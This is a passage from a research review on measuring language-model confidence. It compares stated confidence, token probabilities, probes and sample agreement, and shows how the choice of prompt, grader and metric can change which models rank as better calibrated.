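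Such results could miss some self-knowledge, because models tend to get the same questions right. Kadavath and colleagues looked at questions that only one of two similar models could answer. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's was 0.409 on the first set and 0.477 on the second. P(IK) therefore contained some information about the particular model, but much less than its AUROC on all questions might suggest.

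Probes that use the activations after an answer may also be using information from the answer's wording. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models generated answers normally, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. It also found that crude automatic grading can make a probe look informative when it isn't.

The same paper includes a task designed so that the text of a proposed answer gives no clue to whether it is correct. The model must work out where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. For short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and a measure based on the model's output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. This is better evidence that activations can contain information the output doesn't show, although the difference is much smaller than the gaps in ECE between probes and stated confidence.

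### Giving every method the same labels

An evaluator can answer the objection about labels by fitting a probe for every model in the same way, so that each gets the same help. Each model needs its own probe, because *CHORD* (2026) found that probes moved between three models of about 8 billion parameters performed at close to chance. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) adds that a probe may need refitting whenever its model is retrained. Using the same procedure makes the comparison fairer, but the GSM8K results show that the choice of training questions can still determine which model looks best.

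Another reply is to give the other methods the same labels. Yang and colleagues did this for stated confidence and P(True), using isotonic regression to recalibrate them. They asked for both before the model answered, and got these question-level Brier scores on TriviaQA:

| Method | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, raw | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.081 |
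| P(True), recalibrated | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.142 |
| Sample agreement, 20 samples, no labels | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.141 |
| Probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

Probes beat stated confidence for some models but not all. For Olmo, the probe beat both recalibrated stated confidence and P(True) on all seven question sets in the study. For gpt-oss-20b, recalibrated stated confidence beat the probe on six sets and tied with it on the seventh, and even raw stated confidence beat the probe on five.

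The three models' probe scores are also within 0.014 of each other, while their raw stated scores differ by up to 0.151. An evaluator who used only probes would miss that gpt-oss-20b gives users much more accurate confidence statements than Olmo does.

Recalibration still doesn't make the comparison equal, because isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two answers, while Olmo's probe has 4,096 weights and can learn an entirely new order from the labels. A closer comparison is with a classifier that learns from the same labels but takes only a text embedding of the question as input. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built one with 3,072 inputs. On TriviaQA, which both were trained on, the classifier had a higher AUROC than the probe for five of the six models (0.846 against 0.796 for Mistral 7B, for example). On the questions about cities, the probe had the higher AUROC for all six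 (0.880 against 0.710 for Mistral). The activations therefore contained useful information that the question's text embedding lacked, but it showed up mainly on questions unlike those used in training.

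## Whether the methods measure the same thing

The methods might disagree for either of two reasons. A language model might have a single internal confidence in each answer, which every method measures with some error. Evaluators could then look for the most accurate method and use it to decide which of two models is better calibrated. Alternatively, the methods might measure different things, such as how likely the model is to write a certain string and how reliable it says that string is. In that case, a more accurate method would not settle which model is better calibrated, and evaluators would have to specify the kind of confidence they mean, as in "better calibrated by stated confidence".

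Correlations between the scores offer one test. Suppose two methods measure the same internal confidence and their errors are unrelated. If their correlations with the internal confidence are $r_1$ and $r_2$, their correlation with each other is

$$r_{12} = r_1 r_2$$

Two methods that each have a correlation of 0.9 with a model's internal confidence should have a correlation of 0.81 with each other, while two methods at 0.4 should have a correlation of only 0.16. Two methods can therefore measure the same internal confidence and still correlate weakly, but only if at least one of them measures it badly.

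### How closely the scores agree

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared stated and token confidence in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight classification tasks. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and token confidence was normalized over the answer options. The correlation between the two across individual answers averaged 0.135. If both methods measured one internal confidence equally well, each would correlate with it at only about 0.37.

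The methods seem to agree much better after averaging, but this is partly because instruction-tuned models tend to score higher than base models on both. When the researchers averaged each method's scores for every combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the means was 0.483. It was 0.26 among base models alone and almost exactly zero among instruction-tuned models.

Part of the problem is that instruction-tuned models tend to score near the top of the scale on both measures, which leaves little variation to correlate. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, in which many levels of internal confidence come out as the same number. Their data fit this version of the single-confidence explanation, but the correlations could look the same if stated confidence were a separate quantity with a narrow range.

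In their prompt experiments, adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text, none of which has any bearing on the answer, raised stated confidence and weakened its link with token confidence. Telling the models to reflect their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

Agreement between methods doesn't guarantee calibration. Stated and token confidence were slightly more correlated in instruction-tuned models than in base models (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be due to chance), but the instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191.

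Smaller studies found similarly weak links. In the seven instruction-tuned models that *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* tested, token log-probabilities explained less than 1% of the variation in stated confidence. None of the seven passed the paper's minimum standard for useful stated confidence, so the weak link may only reflect uninformative stated confidence. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, also found little or no correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities in two models. That explanation is less likely there, because the two kinds of score performed about equally well. Unless both were poor, they probably detected partly different errors.

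*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among sampled answers, and probes in five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Stated confidence had a pooled rank correlation of 0.086 with the other two measures, which agreed moderately with each other in most cases. They agreed partly because the researchers trained the probes to predict whether the model's sampled answers would differ.

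They also found little agreement between three ways of asking models for their confidence: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between the three versions were 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247. In the last version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. An evaluator therefore has to specify which version of stated confidence they mean before asking whether it measures the same thing as token confidence.

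Even if all the methods measured one quantity, choosing the best instrument would depend on the metric. Ghosh and colleagues compared recalibrated scores on 842 questions for which they had all three. Besides ECE and the Brier score, they report resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence bins:

$$\mathrm{Resolution} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \bar{a}\bigr)^2$$

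Here $\bar{a}$ is the overall accuracy. Higher resolution is better, because it means that answers with different confidence really do differ in accuracy.

| Method | ECE | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sample agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence ranks first on ECE and last on the other two measures. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, and their stated confidence after recalibration stayed fairly close to 28%, much as if they had given the same confidence for every question.

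### One answer after three prompts

Kim and Kang tested token confidence more directly by changing the text before each answer while keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its label as right or wrong fixed. Only token confidence, measured as length-normalized likelihood, could therefore change the comparison between the methods. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, for a total of 20 combinations of model and question set.

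One text was a bare question followed by "Answer:". Another moved "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply. The third was the original prompt, which had asked the model for the answer and a probability. The averages were:

| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | Token ECE | Token AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| "Answer:" moved to the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
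| Original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, since it never changed.

Average ECE stayed almost the same because improvements in some combinations cancelled out losses in others. If a model is right 20% of the time, a typical confidence of 0.15 is nearly correct and 0.73 is far too high, but if it is right 80% of the time, 0.73 is much closer than 0.15. Token confidence was better calibrated after the original prompt in 8 of the 10 combinations where accuracy was above 50%, and in none of those where it was below 50%.

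Kim and Kang subtracted the ECE of token confidence from the ECE of stated confidence. The average size of this gap was 0.304 after the bare question, and switching to the original prompt changed the gap by an average of 0.287. The switch also changed which method had the better ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations, and in all eight the 95% confidence intervals supported the result under each prompt.

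Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token confidence by an average of 0.134 after the bare question, but token confidence was higher by an average of 0.055 after the original prompt. This is an average shift of 0.189, compared with an average starting gap of 0.145 in either direction, and the shift favoured token confidence in all 20 combinations. The method with the higher AUROC changed in 13 combinations. The intervals supported the change in eight of these, and the other five changes could be due to chance.

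Random measurement error can't explain these shifts, because recalculating the token confidence of a fixed answer after a fixed text gives essentially the same result. A difference in scale can't fully explain them either. When the researchers recalibrated token confidence separately for each text, its Brier score still differed, at 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 after the original prompt. Applying the recalibration fitted for one text to scores from the other made the Brier score worse by 0.124 to 0.149. One answer therefore has several token confidences, which contain different amounts of information about whether the answer is right.

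### Which part of the prompt matters

The original prompt differs from the bare question in several ways, so Kim and Kang added the changes one at a time. Moving "Answer:" made little difference, as the table shows. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess had the largest effect, changing the average AUROC gap from 0.153 in favour of stated confidence to 0.019 in favour of token confidence. Using the full prompt increased token confidence's lead to 0.055.

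The request for a probability therefore wasn't the main cause. Adding it changed token AUROC by 0.002 or 0.033, depending on the order of the edits, though it raised average token confidence. The instruction to be brief probably matters because a chat model often answers a bare question with a full sentence. A short answer then gets a low probability whether it is right or wrong.

Token confidence is also higher for answers generated with the prompt used to measure it. The researchers collected a second set of answers with a prompt that asked only for a short guess. When token confidence was measured after the bare question, the averages for the two sets differed by only 0.008. When it was measured after the original prompt, the answers generated with that prompt scored 0.187 higher than the others. An evaluation would include this advantage only if it used the same prompt to generate the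 answers and to score them.

Changing the prompt generally had less effect on multiple-choice questions. With lettered options on SciQ and MMLU, it moved the ECE gap by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5 9B the gap moved by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. The AUROC gap moved by an average of 0.043, and the winner on AUROC never changed. Letters leave little room for different wordings, but the bare prompt in this test also told the model to give only a letter, which is the kind of instruction that had mattered most on open questions.

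The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, up to Qwen2.5 72B. In base models it was about half as large on ECE, and token AUROC improved in only 9 of 20 combinations. But many base-model answers didn't follow the requested format, so the researchers had to drop most of the answers from three of the five models. They did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

All these results compare two methods within one model. The eight reversals on ECE are changes in which method looks better calibrated for a given model, and Kim and Kang don't rank the models against each other. But the instruction to be brief raised token AUROC by 0.060 for Mistral and by 0.225 for Qwen2.5 7B, and an uneven effect like this could change how the two models compare.

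### What a report should state

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for studies that compare stated and token confidence. For five of the choices, they measured how much a change moved the ECE gap on average:

| Choice to report | Change, bare question | Change, original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt before the scored answer | 0.287 between the two | 0.287 between the two |
| Rule for grading answers | 0.181 | 0.005 |
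| Whether token confidence is for the model's own answer or the reference answer | 0.054 | 0.224 |
| How token probabilities are combined | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| How ECE is estimated | 0.027 or less | 0.010 or less |

The effect of the grading rule depended on the prompt. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy by about 11 points. After the bare question, token confidence was usually below accuracy and stated confidence was above it, so the lower accuracy improved the calibration of token confidence and worsened that of stated confidence. After the original prompt, both scores were above accuracy, so both ECEs got worse and the gap between them stayed the same.

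The checklist also includes the prompt and decoding settings used to produce the answer, the answer format, and a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE. Researchers should give an interval for the gap and call one method better only where the intervals support it. If a model rates an answer that someone else supplied, the report should give the answer's source and exact wording.

Published studies that compare a model's stated confidence with another score don't all get that score from the same kind of prompt. Kim and Kang examined 15 such comparisons from 12 papers, which weren't a representative sample, and found that 11 stated the prompt clearly enough to reproduce. In six of those, the prompt used to get the other score didn't ask for confidence, and in five it did.

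For practical use, the researchers recommend measuring token confidence after the prompt the system will use. This makes the score relevant to that system, but it doesn't give evaluators a neutral prompt for comparing different systems.

### Rewording the prompt or changing the answer

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a more reassuring conclusion about prompts. They tested ten confidence methods on 11 models and four sets of factual questions, with ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across wordings that led to equivalent answers. On SciQ, the score was 0.94 for sequence likelihood and 0.99 for stated confidence, so confidence typically varied by about 0.06 and 0.01 respectively.

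The two studies are compatible because all ten wordings asked for a concise answer, and Kim and Kang found that the presence of such an instruction mattered most. Token confidence can be stable when a prompt is paraphrased and still change greatly when the prompt asks for a different kind of reply. High robustness isn't necessarily good, since a model that always states 95% confidence would get a perfect robustness score.

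Xia and colleagues also checked whether confidence changes when the answer does. They sampled ten answers to each question and compared the scores of answers with different meanings, after allowing for the variation among answers with the same meaning. This sensitivity score is near zero if a method ignores what the answer says:

| Method | Sensitivity, SciQ | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.18 | 0.25 |
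| Sequence likelihood | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Probe after the answer | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Probe before the answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row follows from the design, because a probe that uses only the question gives the same score to every answer. Such a score can still do well on the usual measures. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues used the model's chance of success on each question as its confidence in every answer to that question. ECE was 0.01 and AUROC was 0.83, but sensitivity was zero. A question-only score and a score for a particular answer measure different things, and neither is wrong. The question-only score is suitable for deciding which model should receive a question, but not for choosing between two answers to the same question.

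The low sensitivity of stated confidence is more surprising, because the model states it about a particular answer. Kim and Kang found the same weakness when they put an answer into the model's reply and let the model write only the probability. A correct reference answer received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The two answers received the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. The models did give low confidence to absurd answers, averaging 0.183 when the researchers supplied the answer to a different question.

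The wording of an answer also affected confidence. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative, although both were correct. They were slightly more confident in the plausible wrong answer than in that alternative. This weakens the argument that stated confidence applies to a claim rather than to the words that express it. On questions a model had got wrong, it was about as confident in its own wrong answer as in the correct one.

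### What the activations show

Correlations can't show how a model produces its stated confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) changed activations inside Gemma 3 27B while it rated its answers to trivia questions. They wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence only when it reaches the request for a rating, and whether the rating only reflects its token probabilities.

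The researchers' prompts gave a question and the model's answer, then a line break, then the request for a confidence rating. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and added this difference to the activations at various tokens. Adding it at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the token just before the rating also worked, but mainly in layers 30 to 35. Adding it at the token immediately after the line break had no effect. Since a model processes tokens from left to right, its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that comes later.

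They then swapped line-break activations between questions. Replacing a high-confidence answer's activations with those of a low-confidence answer lowered stated confidence, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence didn't have this effect, so the line break seems to carry information about confidence rather than just the content of the answer.

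Another experiment blocked the connections through which the model reads earlier tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the path from the line break after the answer to the rating changed the rating in up to about 21% of cases. Blocking the path from the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than a control did. The evidence suggests the model forms a confidence signal just after the answer and retrieves it later.

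This signal contains more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on log-probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The activations had an advantage because they contain far more numbers than the six measures. But changing activations at the token that produces the first word of the answer had no effect on stated confidence, which also supports this conclusion.

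The results rule out the simple account that Gemma's stated confidence is a noisy report of its token confidence. Average token log-probability still predicted correctness better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). Kumaran and colleagues found the same role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B, and most of the same evidence in the reasoning model Magistral Small. But their interventions only partly controlled the rating, so other routes through the network may contribute.

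*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examined whether a model's stated confidence uses the same internal information as a probe for accuracy. It covered Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often the model would get a question right, using activations from a prompt that asked only for an answer. Another predicted the model's stated confidence, using activations from a prompt that asked it to state its confidence without solving the problem.

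Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposite. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have useful information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence.

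Two probes can have directions at right angles and still use the same information. For example, if two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second would have a cosine similarity of 0, but their scores would be perfectly correlated. Miao and Ungar therefore also tried to predict accuracy from the directions that predict stated confidence, and vice versa. In each case, these directions accounted for less than 9% of what the activations could explain. This is stronger evidence that the two probes use mostly separate information.

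The relationship also depended on the prompt. When the researchers defined each direction as the difference between average activations, the cosine similarity reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. They attribute this to reasoning interfering with confidence. However, the combined prompt asked for the confidence first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, so the model hadn't yet written any reasoning that could interfere.

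Miao and Ungar then changed the models' activations on each question to move stated confidence towards the accuracy probe's estimate. On a set of maths problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Researchers can therefore control stated confidence and use a probe to improve its calibration. But the improvement came from a probe trained on graded answers, so it doesn't show that the original stated confidence contained the same information.

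The two activation studies measured confidence at different times. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma rate an answer it had already given, while Miao and Ungar had smaller models predict whether they could solve a problem. Stated confidence could reflect a real evaluation in one study and mostly habit in the other.

Even if the signal at Gemma's line break is a single internal confidence that evaluators should read directly, they would first have to decide what the probe should predict. A probe trained to predict stated confidence would reproduce patterns in how the model reports confidence, while one trained to predict correctness could use information that doesn't affect the number the model states. Kumaran and colleagues could detect correctness even at tokens where changing the activations had no effect on the rating.

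Research on models' knowledge of their own abilities has the same difficulty. In their review, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) noted that one study using token confidence found M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05, while Dai and Wang's study of stated confidence found about 0.62 to 0.92. The studies used different models and tasks, so the difference may not come from the method. Liu and colleagues say systematic research on the method's effect is largely absent.

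## Whether changing the method changes the ranking of models

Researchers could test directly whether the method changes the ranking by scoring the same answers from many models with several methods and comparing the resulting rankings, but few studies do this. Most relevant studies aim to compare methods, not models, so the evidence about rankings has to come from their full results tables.

Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, measures how far two orders agree. It takes every pair of models and counts the pairs that are in the same order under both methods ($C$) and the pairs that swap ($D$):

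$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. A value of 0.6 means that one pair in five swaps. (Ties require a small adjustment.)

### Three scores for 80 models

In the largest comparison, Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions. They used one prompt to request a short analysis, an answer letter, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedged wording if the model was unsure. They then took three scores from each response. Token confidence was the length-normalized likelihood of the whole response, including the analysis. Stated confidence was the number the model gave. For the hedging score, they removed that number and had Llama 4 Maverick rate how certain the remaining text sounded. All three scores apply to the same answers, so a model's accuracy is the same under each.

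Tao and colleagues report that the methods mostly agree on how models rank by ECE, especially stated confidence and hedging, and agree less on AUROC. Thirteen closed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI have all three scores in the full results, which makes 78 pairs:

| Methods compared | Pairs that swap on ECE | Pairs that swap on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token and stated | 16 ($\tau$ = 0.57) | 21 ($\tau$ = 0.45) |
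| Token and hedging | 17 ($\tau$ = 0.55) | 26 ($\tau$ = 0.31) |
| Stated and hedging | 5 ($\tau$ = 0.86) | 15 ($\tau$ = 0.61) |

These counts come from the published point estimates, not from Tao and colleagues' own analysis, which covers the whole set of models. Some of the swaps involve tiny differences, but others are large. The clearest are between models with nearly equal accuracy:

| | Accuracy | ECE, token | ECE, stated | ECE, hedging |
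|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.7% | 0.158 | 0.131 | 0.122 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.097 |

GPT-4.1 is the best calibrated of the three by token confidence and the worst by the other two methods. With thousands of answers per model, gaps of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 is the paper's example of an accurate model with poor calibration, but its token ECE was the lowest of the 13 closed models. The ranking of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which have accuracies of 72.6% and 72.2%, also reverses. GPT-4o has the lower ECE by token confidence (0.125 against 0.153) and the higher one by stated confidence (0.208 against 0.165).

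Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini account for most of the 16 swaps between token and stated confidence. In eight of the swaps, the two models differ by at least 0.02 under both methods, and all eight involve Grok 3 or Grok 3 Mini. Without those two models, only six of the remaining 55 pairs swap. The choice between token and stated confidence therefore hardly affected the order of most of these closed models, but it greatly affected the ranking of the two Grok models, which an evaluator could not have identified from the stated scores alone.

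Some of the agreement on ECE probably comes from accuracy, which is the same for all three methods. Ranking the 13 models by accuracy alone puts 68 of the 78 pairs in the same order as ranking them by the ECE of their stated confidence. AUROC doesn't depend on accuracy as directly, and the methods agree less on it.

### Why small models did well on hedging

The hedging score produced some odd rankings on AUROC:

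| | Accuracy | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 0.514 | 0.513 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.7% | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | not available | 0.755 | 0.747 |

The stated confidence of the two small models barely distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. When confidence was measured by hedging instead, both models did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

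Tao and colleagues traced this to the judge, which rated badly formed replies as highly uncertain. A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 questions right, and 40 of its 75 wrong answers are badly formed. The judge gives those 40 a confidence of 0 and everything else 0.9. A right answer then beats 40 of the wrong ones and ties with the other 35, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{40 + 0.5 \times 35}{75} \approx 0.77$$

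This is about what Qwen3-0.6B scored, and the model in the example never expressed any doubt.

The researchers checked their judge on sentences such as "Gary believes it is highly likely that…", which test whether it interprets hedging words correctly but not how it handles garbled replies. They also dropped responses when they couldn't extract an answer or a score. This removed 17% of responses on average, and up to about 5,000 for Qwen3-0.6B. The small models' results therefore describe only the replies that could be parsed.

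A score that flags garbled replies could still help filter out wrong answers, but it is poor evidence that a small model can detect its own errors. Tao and colleagues also measured sample agreement, using ten extra responses per question, for seven Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Switching from hedging to sample agreement reverses the AUROC order of 16 of the 21 pairs of models, because larger models generally did better on agreement and worse on hedging.

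### P(True) and stated confidence in three models

In their study of capability calibration, Yang and colleagues measured stated confidence and P(True) in three open models before the models answered. Their version of P(True) was the probability of "Yes" when a prompt asked whether the model could answer the question. These are the question-level Brier scores, with stated confidence first and P(True) second:

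| Question set | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.272 / 0.170 | 0.246 / 0.325 | 0.120 / 0.244 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.274 / 0.042 | 0.467 / 0.601 | 0.189 / 0.600 |
| GSM8K | 0.044 / 0.127 | 0.046 / 0.048 | 0.025 / 0.030 |
| MATH-500 | 0.063 / 0.139 | 0.098 / 0.112 | 0.019 / 0.022 |
| AIME | 0.213 / 0.179 | 0.409 / 0.473 | 0.058 / 0.145 |
| MMLU | 0.156 / 0.245 | 0.126 / 0.155 | 0.080 / 0.122 |
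| GPQA | 0.267 / 0.152 | 0.272 / 0.342 | 0.107 / 0.193 |

Stated confidence did better than P(True) on every question set for Qwen and gpt-oss-20b, but P(True) did better on four of the seven for Olmo. These differences were enough to change the ranking of the models. gpt-oss-20b had the best stated confidence on all seven sets, but Olmo had the best P(True) on TriviaQA, SimpleQA and GPQA. Of the 21 comparisons between two models, six had a different winner depending on the method. Olmo and Qwen switched places on GSM8K, where they were only 0.001 apart on stated confidence. On SimpleQA, Olmo was 0.085 behind gpt-oss-20b on stated confidence and 0.558 ahead on P(True).

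When Yang and colleagues recalibrate both scores on labelled data, all six reversals disappear, and the three models rank in the same order under both methods on every question set. This suggests that the reversals came from how each model uses the scale, not from a difference in what the two scores can detect.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because some of the recalibrated confidence values contain little information. Olmo's recalibrated stated confidence scored 0.184 on TriviaQA, and using Olmo's average accuracy as the confidence for every question would have scored about 0.19. The score of such a constant forecast depends only on how much the model's success rate varies between questions, which is the same for every method of measuring confidence. Two methods that both produce nearly uninformative confidence values will therefore rank models alike.

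### Two prompts for stated confidence

Kim and Kang found that changing the prompt can reverse a comparison between methods, and Wu and colleagues' results on SimpleQA showed that it can also reorder models within one method. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked ten closed models whether pieces of text were faithful to their sources. Each model gave a True or False verdict on 2,700 examples, with a confidence from 0 to 100 for each.

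The basic prompt included a guide to what the confidence levels mean. The extended prompt also warned the model that it had been consistently overconfident, and told it to argue for "True", then for "False", and then decide. Hsiao measured adaptive ECE, which uses bins with equal numbers of answers:

| | Basic prompt (rank) | Extended prompt (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% (1) | 4.1% (2) |
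| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% (2) | 5.9% (5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% (3) | 3.3% (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% (4) | 7.6% (6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% (5) | 8.1% (7) |
| o1 | 11.0% (6) | 5.8% (4) |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% (7) | 4.4% (3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% (8) | 9.1% (8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% (9) | 11.2% (9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% (10) | 13.5% (10) |

Every model improved, but by different amounts. Nine of the 45 pairs of models swap order, which gives a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.6, and GPT-4.1 moves from seventh place to third. The ranking changes about as much as it does between token and stated confidence for the closed models that Tao and colleagues tested, although both rankings here come from a method with the same name.

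The count is this report's own calculation from Hsiao's point estimates, and it includes some very close swaps. Claude Sonnet 4 and o1, for example, swap places but differ by only 0.1 points under the extended prompt. Hsiao's significance tests compare the two prompts within each model, not one model with another. The firmest change is GPT-4.1's rise from 1.5 points behind GPT-5.2 to 3.2 points ahead, even though its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false cases) fell from 81.7% to 79.3%.

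Hsiao also tested the additions separately. The warning lowered calibration error by an average of 4.5 points in the five older models and 3.6 points in the five newer ones, while the debate alone made almost no difference. Using both additions helped the older models more, which reversed the ranking of the two groups on the same examples. The newer models had the lower average error under the basic prompt (11.0% against 11.3%), but the older models had the lower one under the extended prompt (6.7% against 7.9%).

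In a related test, Hsiao compared how well scores from four GPT models matched experts' ratings of summaries. The match improved steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 when the scores were based on stated confidence, but went up and down when they were based on logprobs. The test measures agreement with people rather than calibration, but it is another case where progress between generations shows up under only one method.

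### Changes in the question, the parser and the grader

An evaluator can also ask a model whether to keep or withdraw each answer, instead of asking for a confidence number. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) collected stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions. Twenty of them had also taken a separate keep-or-withdraw test with 524 questions. Those 20 models' AUROCs on the two tests had a rank correlation of 0.00. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on the keep-or-withdraw test, but its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.769, among the better results. Gemma 3 12B passed a validity check on the keep-or-withdraw test, but its AUROC on MMLU was 0.505, near chance.

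A correlation of zero is striking because the MMLU results were stable. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, the models' AUROCs on the two halves had a correlation of 0.868. But the two tests differed in both their questions and their way of asking, so the study can't show which difference changed the order. Some models also made very few errors on the keep-or-withdraw test (DeepSeek-R1 made six), so their AUROCs there are imprecise.

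A software error can change a model's rank. The first version of the same paper gave GPT-oss-120B an AUROC of 0.530, which would put it 30th of the 33 models. Cacioli later found that the program reading the responses had filled in a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find a number, and had done so for 980 of this model's 1,500 answers. On the answers where GPT-oss-120B gave a number, its AUROC was 0.800, which is second place. But that figure covers only 518 questions, and they aren't a random sample.

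Grading can have a similar effect on token confidence. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) compared four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 TriviaQA questions. The measure was the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the confidence score removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct}; \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

$H$ is the entropy of correctness, and $I$ is the mutual information between correctness and confidence. The ratio $I/H$ is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if confidence completely determines correctness.

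The original grader required an answer to match an accepted form almost exactly, so it often rejected correct answers that came inside a longer sentence. It rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. When Cacioli changed the rule to accept any response that contained a correct form, agreement with human graders rose from 76% to 86%. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its score fell from 0.328 to 0.206. It dropped from first of the four models to third on TriviaQA, and from first to last on a second question set, although the token probabilities hadn't changed. The other three models kept their order on TriviaQA, so the error mainly affected the model whose style of answering the grader handled worst.

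A ranking can also come from a metric that doesn't suit the task. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Cacioli that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked models in exactly opposite orders. Cacioli has since dropped the M-ratio for this kind of test. The M-ratio needs a task with two alternatives, and on open questions the calculation forces it close to 1 regardless of how informative the model's confidence is.

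### Base models against post-trained models

The dispute over whether post-training harms calibration is also a dispute over how to rank a base model against its post-trained version. In its GPT-4 report (2023), OpenAI found that the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. Proskurina and colleagues also found worse calibration after post-training in all nine of their comparisons of open models.

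Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than the agreement among their sampled answers. Their results mainly compare methods within chat models, so they don't show whether a chat model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its base model's.

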